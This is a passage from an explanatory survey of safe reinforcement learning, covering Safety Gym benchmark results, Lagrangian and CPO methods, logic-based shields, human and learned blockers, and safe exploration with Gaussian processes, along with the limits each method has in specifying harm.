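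The levels also differ in how many objects they contain, but Safety Gym's environment builder can remove that difference. It lets a user decide, for each kind of object, whether contact counts as unsafe. A user could therefore make two copies of Goal1 with identical layouts, physics and rewards, but treat hitting the vase as unsafe in only one of them. This would be a software version of the example of the two stacks of paper. A robot could not tell which copy it was in from how the vase moves when hit. It would need the cost signal, which it receives only after hitting the vase.

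Newer benchmarks contain similar stipulations. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second at level 1, 1.97 at level 2 and 1.31 at level 3. Walking at 2 metres per second is therefore safe at the first level and unsafe at the other two. In another task, a six-legged robot has to keep certain feet off the floor, and the number of forbidden feet rises from two to four.

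A benchmark's designers have to stipulate what counts as harm, since nobody owns a simulated vase or minds if it breaks. Leaving the vase out of the constraints is therefore not a mistake in the way that forgetting a real vase would be. This choice supports the premise that an environment's dynamics do not reveal which outcomes are unsafe, but it is not evidence that the designers of a real robot would overlook something important.

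### A warning before the harm

Island Navigation, a gridworld in which a robot must reach a goal without touching water, gives its agent much more useful information than Safety Gym does. At every step, the agent receives the Manhattan distance to the nearest water, which counts horizontal and vertical moves. The robot moves one cell at a time, so this distance can change by at most 1 per step, and no single move can put the robot in the water when the distance is 2 or more. An agent that understood this could safely try any direction until the distance fell to 1.

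The cost in Safety Gym stays at 0 until the robot does something unsafe. The robot has sensors that detect nearby objects before it touches them, and each of these sensors detects only one kind of object. But the readings don't indicate which kinds are unsafe, so the robot has to find out by incurring costs.

The constraint in Island Navigation is also stricter than a limit on average cost, because it applies at every step. Leike and colleagues suggest several ways to use the agent's distance to the water, such as building the constraint into the learning algorithm or adding a fail-safe policy that takes over when the agent is about to violate the constraint.

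Designers only need to detect when a robot is wet to penalize it for entering the water, but they need to know where all the water is to give it such a warning in advance.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms in the 18 environments at levels 1 and 2. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that ignore costs. Two more, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, add the Lagrangian penalty to these. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates the penalty from scratch at each update instead of gradually adjusting it. The researchers trained each algorithm three times in each environment, using a different random seed each time. Each run lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo.

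The results are averages relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 on each measure:

| Measure | TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.094 | 0.784 | 0.331 | 0.24 |
| Violation | 1.132 | 0.593 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Cost rate | 1.004 | 0.646 | 0.265 | 0.245 |

Return is the reward per episode at the end of training, and violation is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit of 25 at that point. The cost rate is the number of unsafe steps divided by the total number of steps over the whole of training.

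The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated violations by the end of training, but earned only about a quarter to a third as much reward as PPO. CPO earned most of PPO's reward, but its violations were still more than half of PPO's. This was surprising because an earlier study had found that CPO enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods did. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors in the algorithm. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that the scores do not show the best that each could do.

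Some of the violation scores are probably low because the robot barely did its task. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, although unconstrained algorithms taught the same robot to walk and reach its goals. Constrained algorithms did better with Point, for which TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.565.

A low violation rate at the end of training is also weak evidence of how many violations occurred during it. The limit of 25 per 1,000 steps is a cost rate of 0.025, so a Point robot that averaged this rate over its 10 million training steps would still have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

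All three measures also depend on the cost function. Two robots in Goal1 with the same rewards and costs receive identical scores even if one never touches the vase and the other hits it in every episode. The results are good evidence of how well an algorithm avoids harm as the cost function defines it, but not of whether that definition leaves anything out.

### Results on newer benchmarks

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same methods and similar tasks. For example, *CSPO* (2026) compares its new algorithm with PPO-Lagrangian on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium.

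In Ji and colleagues' own tests on Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian reduced costs by 98% on tasks with a speed limit, but also reduced reward by 45%. It was less reliable at navigation, where its average cost exceeded the limit in six of 20 level 1 tasks, compared with 12 for CPO.

Tomilin and colleagues had much more computing power. Their simulator runs on graphics processors, so they could train each algorithm for 500 million steps from ten random seeds. They tested eight tasks at three levels each, for 24 cases in total. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of cases, more than any other method, but it earned the highest reward among the safe algorithms in only two. P3O earned the highest reward among the safe algorithms in eight cases, although it met the limit in only 71%.

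They also checked how much the number of seeds affects such comparisons. With three seeds, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score, and with five it was 22%. On two tasks, three seeds gave a misleadingly small margin because the first few runs happened to agree. Ray and colleagues' averages should be steadier because they cover 18 environments, but three seeds are too few to confirm small differences, such as the one between the two Lagrangian methods.

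Other recent papers report worse results for Lagrangian methods. *SteinGate* (2026), which introduces a competing algorithm, reports that in its own comparison the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO stayed above the cost limit for long periods. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian had a violation rate of 20.8% on a driving task after one or two million training steps.

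These tests used different tasks and settings, and the driving task involved far less training than Tomilin and colleagues' experiments. Ji and colleagues say the success of Lagrangian methods depends heavily on their settings, but Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed close to the limit under most of the settings they tried. It is therefore still uncertain how reliably the method satisfies its limit.

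The evidence about harm during training is clearer. On a task in which a humanoid robot has to stay below a speed limit, all four constrained algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues examined met the limit at the end, but three of them exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit. On two navigation tasks, every algorithm noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. These agents had a complete cost function, at least by the benchmark's standard, and still caused harm while learning what it penalised.

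### Do constraints only move the problem?

The objection that constraints only move the problem comes from research on AI alignment, or getting agents to do what their users intend. Ray and colleagues accept that handwritten specifications can fail, for example by omitting a penalty for something unsafe, but give several reasons to use constraints anyway.

Ray and colleagues first point out that nobody has to write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too. This answers the complaint that people cannot write down everything they care about. But a learned cost function still depends on information from people, and it can be wrong, particularly about harms that the data do not cover. They did not test learning cost functions in Safety Gym, but recommended it for future research.

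They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward function for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, whereas a rule against hitting people applies to both. If this is right, designers could reuse one cost function for many tasks and correct it whenever they found a gap. It would then probably become more complete than reward functions each written for a single task. But any harm it still omitted would be left out of the specification for every task.

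Some prohibitions also depend on the task. In Safety Gym's Button environments, pressing the highlighted button earns a reward and pressing any other button can incur a cost. Once the robot presses the highlighted button, a different one lights up, so the action that was just rewarded may now be unsafe. A rule against hitting people would likewise need an exception for a robot that performs chest compressions.

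Ray and colleagues suggest testing how well an agent keeps to its safety requirements when its task changes, and how quickly it adapts when the requirements change but the task stays the same. Tomilin and colleagues have since tried something close to the second test by training agents on successively harder levels of the same task. This improved the performance of most algorithms on a robotic arm task, but on a navigation task it was no better than training on the hardest level from the start. Neither result bears directly on the conjecture, which is about whether a description of harm remains correct when the task changes.

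"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also argues that separate limits save designers from guessing a trade-off. With a fixed penalty, a designer who wants at most one collision per thousand trips can't calculate the right penalty before training. If it is too low, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer states the collision rate and the algorithm searches for the penalty. This is an improvement because people can discuss and check a collision rate much more easily than a penalty weight. Combining several harms into one measure loses part of this benefit, since the designer again has to decide how many accidents of one kind are as bad as one of another.

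Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does not ensure safety throughout training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. The Lagrangian method does not ensure this either, because it raises λ only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Stating a limit instead of a penalty helps only with harms the designer has thought of, so a designer who forgets about the vase will not set a limit for breaking it.

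## Shields and human blockers

The Lagrangian method cannot prevent an agent's first accidents. A more direct approach is to check each action before it takes effect and stop the ones that would cause harm. A shield, which a computer derives from a safety rule written as a logical formula, can do this. So can a blocker, which is either a person who watches the agent or a classifier trained to imitate that person. A person may recognise harms that the formula's writer forgot to include.

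### Deriving a shield from a formula

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write their safety rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", so G(level > 0) means that the level in a tank is always above zero. X means "at the next step".

Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, because the heater's consumption depends in some unknown way on how full the tank is. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The whole rule is

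G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open).

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

This is a safety specification in the technical sense, meaning that any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. A computer can therefore translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. To enforce the rule about wear, the automaton only has to track whether the valve is open and how recently it switched.

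The automaton can detect an overflow but not predict one, so the designers also supply a coarse model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. In the tank model, the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres per second when the valve is open, and between −1 and 0 when it is closed. The model leaves out the heater. It can be much simpler than the real environment, as long as it allows for everything that environment might do.

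The computer then combines the automaton and the model into a game with two players, the environment and the system. At each step, the environment picks any change in the level that the model allows, and the system picks a setting for the valve. The system wins if the game never reaches the error state. Its winning region is the set of states from which it can always avoid the error state, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if the next state is certain to be in the winning region.

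The game for the tank has 602 states, but part of the winning region is easy to work out by hand. In whole litres, the level must never go above 99. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, up to 2 litres could flow in while nobody uses any water, so the level must be 97 or lower. For two more seconds the limit is 95, and for three it is 93. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93.

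Suppose the shield let the agent open the valve when the level was 94. The level could rise to 96, then 98, then 100. At 98 the valve would have to stay open for another second, so the agent would have to either break the rule about wear or risk an overflow. A shield that waited until the tank was nearly full would therefore act too late. The same applies at the bottom of the tank. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres could drain, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

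These margins are set for the worst case, and opening the valve at 94 would often be harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield still interferes as little as possible, given the model. It blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. But the agent can never find out whether opening the valve at 95 would have saved energy.

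A shield can either give an agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In the second arrangement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two gridworlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. These results are good, but the tasks were small simulations whose dynamics the researchers knew well enough to model.

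### What is bad and what leads to it

A shield depends on a formula that defines what is bad and a model that describes what could lead to it, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

If the tank's pump can actually deliver 3 litres per second, the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93, and the level could reach 102 three seconds later. The cause is an error in the model, since the formula was correct. The system automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes, so the guarantee no longer holds once that happens.

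Now suppose the incoming water is cold and somebody is in the shower. Even with a perfect model of the plumbing, the shield will let the agent fill the tank and chill the water, because no part of the formula concerns temperature.

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main downside is that "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe needs to be available". They consider this unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state, because without such a model there is no way to know which actions are permitted. This remark mainly concerns the effort of building the abstraction, since they take the formula as given. But they also write that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only by using external knowledge, which is close to the claim that safe exploration needs some source of information about harm.

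Later researchers have made the model easier to obtain. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues built shields for Atari games. These shields need only the game's emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead, so nobody has to write an abstraction by hand. The researchers still had to describe safe behaviour, and they wrote 42 properties for 31 games. The best agents then available violated most of these properties, so training for a high score had not taught them to behave safely by the researchers' definition.

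*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a tool that lets programmers add a shield to a training script in three steps. In one of its tests, an agent crosses a grid where it can slip into lava. The shielded agents fell in only a few times, but the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. The user specifies the harm with the expression F "AgentLava", where F means "eventually" and "AgentLava" labels certain states. If the user attached that label to the goal instead, the shield would keep the agent away from the goal.

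*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes shielding as a method that ensures provable safety. This is accurate if safety means compliance with the formula and if the environment behaves as the model allows.

### Shields that change while running

A fixed formula works poorly for an agent that enters unfamiliar places. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that can see obstacles only when they are close. The designers give its shield a finite set of possible safety requirements, and the robot's sensors reveal which apply at each moment.

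In the experiments, the robot sees a square area around itself. At the coarsest setting, the shield divides this square into 20 × 20 = 400 cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. Covering every possible arrangement of obstacles would require computing 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the shields for the occupied cells as the robot moves. The combined shield allows only actions that every individual shield allows. Sometimes this leaves no action, for instance if one obstacle forces the robot to turn left and another forces it to turn right, so the algorithm also rules out any action that could lead to such a dead end.

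The robot cannot observe what lies outside the square, so the shield treats everything there as unsafe. It allows an action only if the robot could then stay inside the visible area forever. When the robot moves and sees a new area, the old shield remains in use until a new one can guarantee safety from the robot's current position. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move. In simulation, the robot never hit anything, though it sometimes got stuck. Adapting the shield was up to five times faster than recomputing it. Corsi and colleagues tested their shields on controllers that had finished training, but they expect the shields to work during training too.

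The robot discovers where the obstacles are, but the designers decided beforehand that hitting an obstacle is bad and which sensor readings count as an obstacle. If the sensors classify a sleeping cat as floor, the shield will let the robot run over the cat.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that revises its own specification. The designers state their assumptions about the environment. When the agent's observations contradict an assumption, a program that infers logical rules from examples repairs the specification and computes a new shield.

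An agent can often detect errors in its model of the environment by comparing predictions with observations. In the water tank, a rise of 3 litres in one second would contradict the assumed maximum of 2 and trigger a repair. An omission in the definition of harm need not produce any such conflict. A cold shower, for example, is consistent with every assumption, so it would not trigger a repair.

### A person who stops the agent

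*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) puts a person between the agent and its environment. At each step the person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. A program stores every state and proposed action, labeled by whether the person blocked the action.

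Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so Saunders and colleagues use these labels to train a classifier called the Blocker. Once the Blocker performs well on labelled examples left out of its training, it permanently replaces the person. Letting one catastrophe through is much worse than stopping a harmless action, so the researchers set the Blocker to stop doubtful actions too.

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They avoid a more formal definition and let the overseer decide which actions qualify. Like Amodei and colleagues, they do not expect hand-coded protection to work in complex settings. The specification therefore exists only in the overseer's judgment until the labels record part of it.

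The experiments used three Atari games. Researchers do not normally care how often an agent dies in a video game, so Saunders and colleagues had to stipulate what would count as a catastrophe in each.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
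| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could react. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked for other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden part of the screen.

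Road Runner was harder because there were more ways to die. The final death rate was 50 times lower than without oversight, but at 0.0001 per frame, the agent still died about 100 times in a million frames. An earlier version of the Blocker worked well at first, but later in training the agent reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 frames of training data. After retraining, the average death rate was 20 times lower. The original labels were therefore an unreliable record of the overseer's judgment, even though the catastrophe was simple enough to define in one sentence.

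The same is true of the other two games. A programmer with access to the state of the game could probably have written each rule as a short formula. The experiments are good evidence that a classifier can learn some simple rules from a person's decisions, but they do not test the more interesting claim that people's judgment can protect against harms that nobody could have written down.

### Penalties without blocking

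Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no catastrophe could be worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but in all three games the rate never appeared to reach zero.

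The researchers investigated why in Pong. They took an agent that had mastered the game under a Blocker and measured how often it attempted the forbidden move. While the agent continued to learn, it tried the move about once in 80 episodes. When they stopped its learning and made it always choose its preferred action, it never did. Stopping the learning reduced the attempts even when the agent still chose its actions partly at random.

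They conclude that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it continues to train. An agent that rarely makes a forbidden move also rarely receives the penalty, so it gradually forgets how bad the move is. Its probability of making the move when given the opportunity varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent had to cause the catastrophe again before it relearned to avoid the move.

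The researchers tested only one learning algorithm for forgetting, and others may forget less. But the experiment shows that a correct and very large penalty is not always enough. With a Blocker in place, the agent could forget without causing harm, because the Blocker stopped changing after its training.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person has to spend on oversight as

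C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the average time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs to see in its training data, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because the untrained agent attempted something catastrophic once in every 166 observations. After it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise, because examples of what to block come up less often.

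N also depends on how varied the harms are. If an environment had ten kinds of catastrophe, each as simple as the one in Pong, the Blocker might need ten times as many examples. At the same overall rate of catastrophes, collecting them would take 44 hours instead of 4.4. Some harms would also appear only late in training. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing an agent until it had found all the ledges in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, would take at least a year.

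They suggest several ways to reduce the human labor needed, such as having people explain why an action is catastrophic, or calling them only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. The second method needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, because if it misses a new kind of danger, nobody will be watching when the agent reaches it.

### Intervention learning on real robots

More recent methods need far less human time. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot without a reward function. A person with a joystick takes over whenever the robot does something undesirable. The algorithm then gives a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the person overrode, and passes these values back to earlier steps. It also trains the robot to copy the person.

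Training took about 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. Peng and colleagues then tested the delivery robot without human help in a corridor, running 20 trials of each task. It made every emergency stop correctly, but succeeded in 85% of trials with fixed obstacles and 90% of trials with a person walking nearby. Some of the failures may not have been dangerous, because getting stuck also counted as a failure.

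This method needs no written specification of the task or the harms. But a person may take over because the robot is about to hit somebody or because it is drifting slowly towards a wall, and the algorithm assigns −1 in both cases. Saunders and colleagues wanted to treat catastrophes more strictly than minor mistakes, but this signal does not distinguish the two.

Other researchers have automated most of the interventions. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a robotic arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A scheduler gives control of the arm to the learning policy, to a program that follows a plan for the task, or to a controller that steers back towards a demonstrated path. People controlled the arm for an average of 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator makes the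 corrections. The average success rate was also higher, at 89.67% compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL.

The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using the two automated helpers and for taking a long time. It contains no separate term for safety. A person can override the arm at any time, and Lin and colleagues report that overrides happened mostly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. Their system largely automates help with the task but still relies on a person as the last protection against danger.

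The 0.77% figure also measures how long people controlled the arm, not how long they had to pay attention. On the longest task, people controlled it for 0.30% of a 131-minute run, or about 24 seconds. Someone ready to step in at any moment would have had to watch for much longer.

*UniIntervene* (2026), which presents the predecessor of this system, suggests that the main problem in training robots with human help is slow, unproductive exploration, and that catastrophic failure matters less. This is plausible for an arm that folds towels, but less so for a robot that works among people, where the harm from a single failure could outweigh all the time saved.

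### Recognising harm and defining it

People can often recognise things they cannot define. An overseer in an office might stop the cleaning robot just before it hits a vase, even though nobody had listed vases as fragile. The overseer can also consider context, for example by letting the robot throw away old menus but not handwritten notes. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies that take over in risky situations are especially useful when it is easier to recognise the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour than to work out the best policy.

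Blocking therefore doesn't require a complete written rule. But an overseer has to recognise the harm early enough to prevent it. Saunders and colleagues made this easy by using only catastrophes they call locally avoidable, meaning the agent can avert them by changing course at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer only had to move the paddle up when it got too close to the bottom.

They did not treat losing a point in Pong as a catastrophe, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, and an overseer would have to be good enough at the game to spot it. The water tank has the same problem over a shorter time. A person may notice at 98 litres that the tank is about to overflow, but the valve may have to stay open for another second. To prevent the overflow, the person would have to intervene at 94 litres, when nothing looks wrong.

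An overseer therefore needs both kinds of information that a shield needs. To prevent an overflow, the overseer must know that overflows are bad and have some idea of what leads to one. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes a method for training an assembly robot in which an experienced installer intervenes to keep the robot within a "safety-recoverability envelope". The installer must judge both whether the robot is doing damage and whether it can still recover.

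Human blockers have a much harder task when the harm comes long after the action. If a robot cleans the floor with a solvent that slowly poisons the staff, an ordinary overseer would never see an accident about to happen. A chemist could block the robot the first time it reached for the solvent without having written a rule against it, but only by already knowing what the solvent does.

Some harms are invisible to the overseer even when they are immediate. A robot might drill into a cable behind a wall, or a heating controller might let carbon monoxide build up in a room. An overseer who sees nothing wrong will not intervene, and the stored label will record the action as safe. Collecting more labels from the same person would only train the classifier to allow such actions more consistently. This is also a problem of incomplete objectives, but here harms are omitted because the overseer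 cannot perceive them, rather than because a designer forgot to write them down.

A shield can enforce a written rule against harms that a human overseer would not notice. For example, a shield connected to a gas sensor could enforce a limit on carbon monoxide. It could also act within milliseconds, whereas Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to judge each observation. Adding a human overseer could cover harms that nobody wrote down, but the system would still miss a harm that nobody had thought of and the overseer could not detect.

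The advantage of human judgment also shrinks when a classifier, the Blocker, replaces the overseer. The overseer can respond to something new, but the Blocker can only extend the decisions in its training data, so it is a fixed specification made of examples. If the office buys an aquarium a month after the overseer leaves, nobody will have checked whether the Blocker treats it like a vase or like an empty patch of floor.

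## Learning constraints from safety measurements and demonstrations

A constraint can be unknown in more than one way. A hiker in fog may know that cliffs are dangerous but not where they are, while a small child may see a cliff without knowing that it is dangerous. Two families of methods are meant to let an agent start with unknown constraints. In one, the agent measures a safety quantity as it explores and works out where it can safely go. In the other, it infers from experts' behavior what they treat as forbidden. If either could begin with no information about harm, it would refute the thesis that such information always comes from a written rule, a source of judgments or a safe seed.

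### Exploring outwards from a safe point

Suppose a robot is exploring a straight corridor with a boiler somewhere along it. Temperatures above 40°C damage its battery, so its designers define a safety quantity q(x) as 40 minus the temperature at position x, and require it to stay at or above 0. They also know that the temperature changes by at most 1°C per metre. The robot starts at x = 0, where it is 37°C, so q is 3. No point within 3 metres can be hotter than 40°C, so the robot may go anywhere between x = −3 and x = 3.

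The robot drives to x = 3 and measures q = 2, which extends the safe range to x = 5. At 5 it measures 1.5, which extends the range to 6.5, and at 6.5 it measures 0.5, which extends the range to 7. At 7 it measures 0 and stops. It has found the edge of the safe region without crossing it and without being given a map of the temperatures.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use this reasoning in an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the best of many options without trying any that fall below a safety threshold. In their notation, a new point x′ is safe if some point x that the algorithm already considers safe satisfies

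ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here ℓ(x) is a lower bound on the safety quantity at x, L is the most that quantity can change per unit of distance, d is the distance between the two points, and h is the threshold. In the corridor, L is 1 and h is 0.

The lower bound is necessary because real measurements are noisy. SafeOpt models the safety quantity as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. This gives every point an estimated value μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near past measurements and larger further away. The lower bound is μ − βσ, where β sets how conservative the bound is. If μ at the starting point is 3, σ is 0.25 and β is 2, the lower bound is 2.5, and the robot may go only 2.5 metres. Measuring again at the same place reduces σ and lets the robot go further.

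At each step, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the safe points that might either enlarge the safe region or turn out to be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, with high probability it never tries an unsafe point and eventually finds a point almost as good as the best one it can safely reach.

That may not be the best one overall. If the corridor is too hot between 7 and 9 metres but cool beyond that, the robot will never get to the far side. A reading high enough to certify a point beyond the hot stretch would also certify the hot stretch itself, so no correct reading can be that high. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) raises this problem for SafeOpt and related algorithms. The algorithm it proposes avoids the problem by assuming more about the seed, so people have to know more about what is safe before learning starts.

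### Knowing that heat is the danger

The corridor robot learns where it is hot, but not that heat is bad or that 40 degrees is the limit. If it carries vaccines that spoil above 38 degrees, it will ruin them by the time it reaches 5 metres, and its readings will be the same as if it were carrying paper.

The experiments with SafeOpt involve similar choices. In one, Sui and colleagues used film ratings and treated a film as unsafe for a user if the user's rating was below the average of all ratings. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, which included *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, were all above the threshold. A standard algorithm with no safety rule recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer* fourth, which the user had rated below the threshold.

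Another experiment used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries to look for electrode settings that produced strong muscle activity. Sui and colleagues also used muscle activity as the safety quantity, because poor settings are often painful as well as bad for rehabilitation. But a setting that hurt the rat and still produced strong muscle activity would have counted as safe. SafeOpt very rarely chose a setting that produced muscle activity below the safety threshold, which is good evidence that it can satisfy a constraint on the quantity it measures but weaker evidence that it would avoid causing pain.

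Later methods apply the same idea to agents that have to travel between points. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* considers a Mars rover that may be damaged if it attempts a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, it must also be able to return from any place it enters.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents an algorithm that reduces the number of measurements the rover needs. Any ordinary learning algorithm can suggest where the rover should go next. If the measurements so far don't show whether the suggestion is safe, the rover takes more at safe places that will help decide. In simulated tests on maps of 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of starting points and destinations on each, the method needed about 30% as many measurements as the 2016 method to find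 a first safe path.

Turchetta and colleagues set the rover's slope limit at 25 degrees, to leave a margin below the 30 degrees it can climb. The rover learns how steep the ground is as it explores, but the engineers choose the limit. They also have to give it an initial set of states known to be safe, since without one it might fail on its first move.

### What if the safety quantity changes too quickly?

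If the temperature in the corridor can actually change by 2 degrees per metre, it could be 43 degrees only 3 metres from the start. The robot would classify that point as safe and drive there.

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on two such assumptions about smoothness, a maximum rate of change, L, and a bound on the function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is by the standards of the Gaussian process. The norm bound determines how large β has to be. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can seldom derive this bound from what they know about a real system. The theoretically correct β can also make the algorithm too cautious to explore at all. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation had used a convenient value, such as 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee.

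Fiedler and colleagues tested a β of 2 by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function. Even with a correct upper bound on the function's rate of change, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe point in 2,862 of the runs. The safety threshold was only slightly below the function's average value, so much of the space was probably unsafe, and other functions could give very different results. In a related test on 100 functions, the estimated range failed to contain the true function about 27% of the time on average, but the rate varied enormously between functions. These tests do not directly contradict Turchetta and colleagues, who used a β of 3 and considered it safe in practice.

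Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety does not depend on the norm bound. It still needs L, the maximum rate of change, but they argue that this quantity has a clear practical meaning. An engineer may well know how quickly the temperature can vary along a corridor. The agent cannot learn this limit safely from its own measurements, though, because those measurements would have to be safe before L was known.

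Further measurements can show that L is wrong, though perhaps too late, but they can't show that the designers should have been measuring something else. The same is true of a shield's model of a water tank.

### When the agent does not know what its actions do

In the Mars rover example, the outcome of each move is known in advance. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash et al., 2019) drops this assumption and also does without a safety function. It defines a state as safe if the robot can return from it to the seed, which for a flying robot might be a set of hovering positions.

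The robot works out what an untried action could do from similar actions it has already taken. Suppose it has used a certain rotor setting before and now considers using it from a starting point 10 centimetres away. If the distance between the two results is at most twice the distance between the starting points, the robot will end up within 20 centimetres of the earlier result. It takes the action only if it knows a way back from everywhere it could end up.

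This method comes close to using only the dynamics for exploration, but the seed still specifies what the robot must be able to return to. If the designers included hovering just above somebody's head in the seed, the robot would treat that position as safe. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's return criterion, the method also allows a robot to do harm on the way, as long as it can still get back.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics instead of the constraint. The algorithm maintains a set of plausible models of how the system responds to actions. In its practical form, it accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit under the worst of these models. Among the accepted policies, it first chooses those that reveal most about the dynamics, and later those that earn the most reward. The paper includes a proof that, with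 high probability, an idealised version stays within the limit in every episode.

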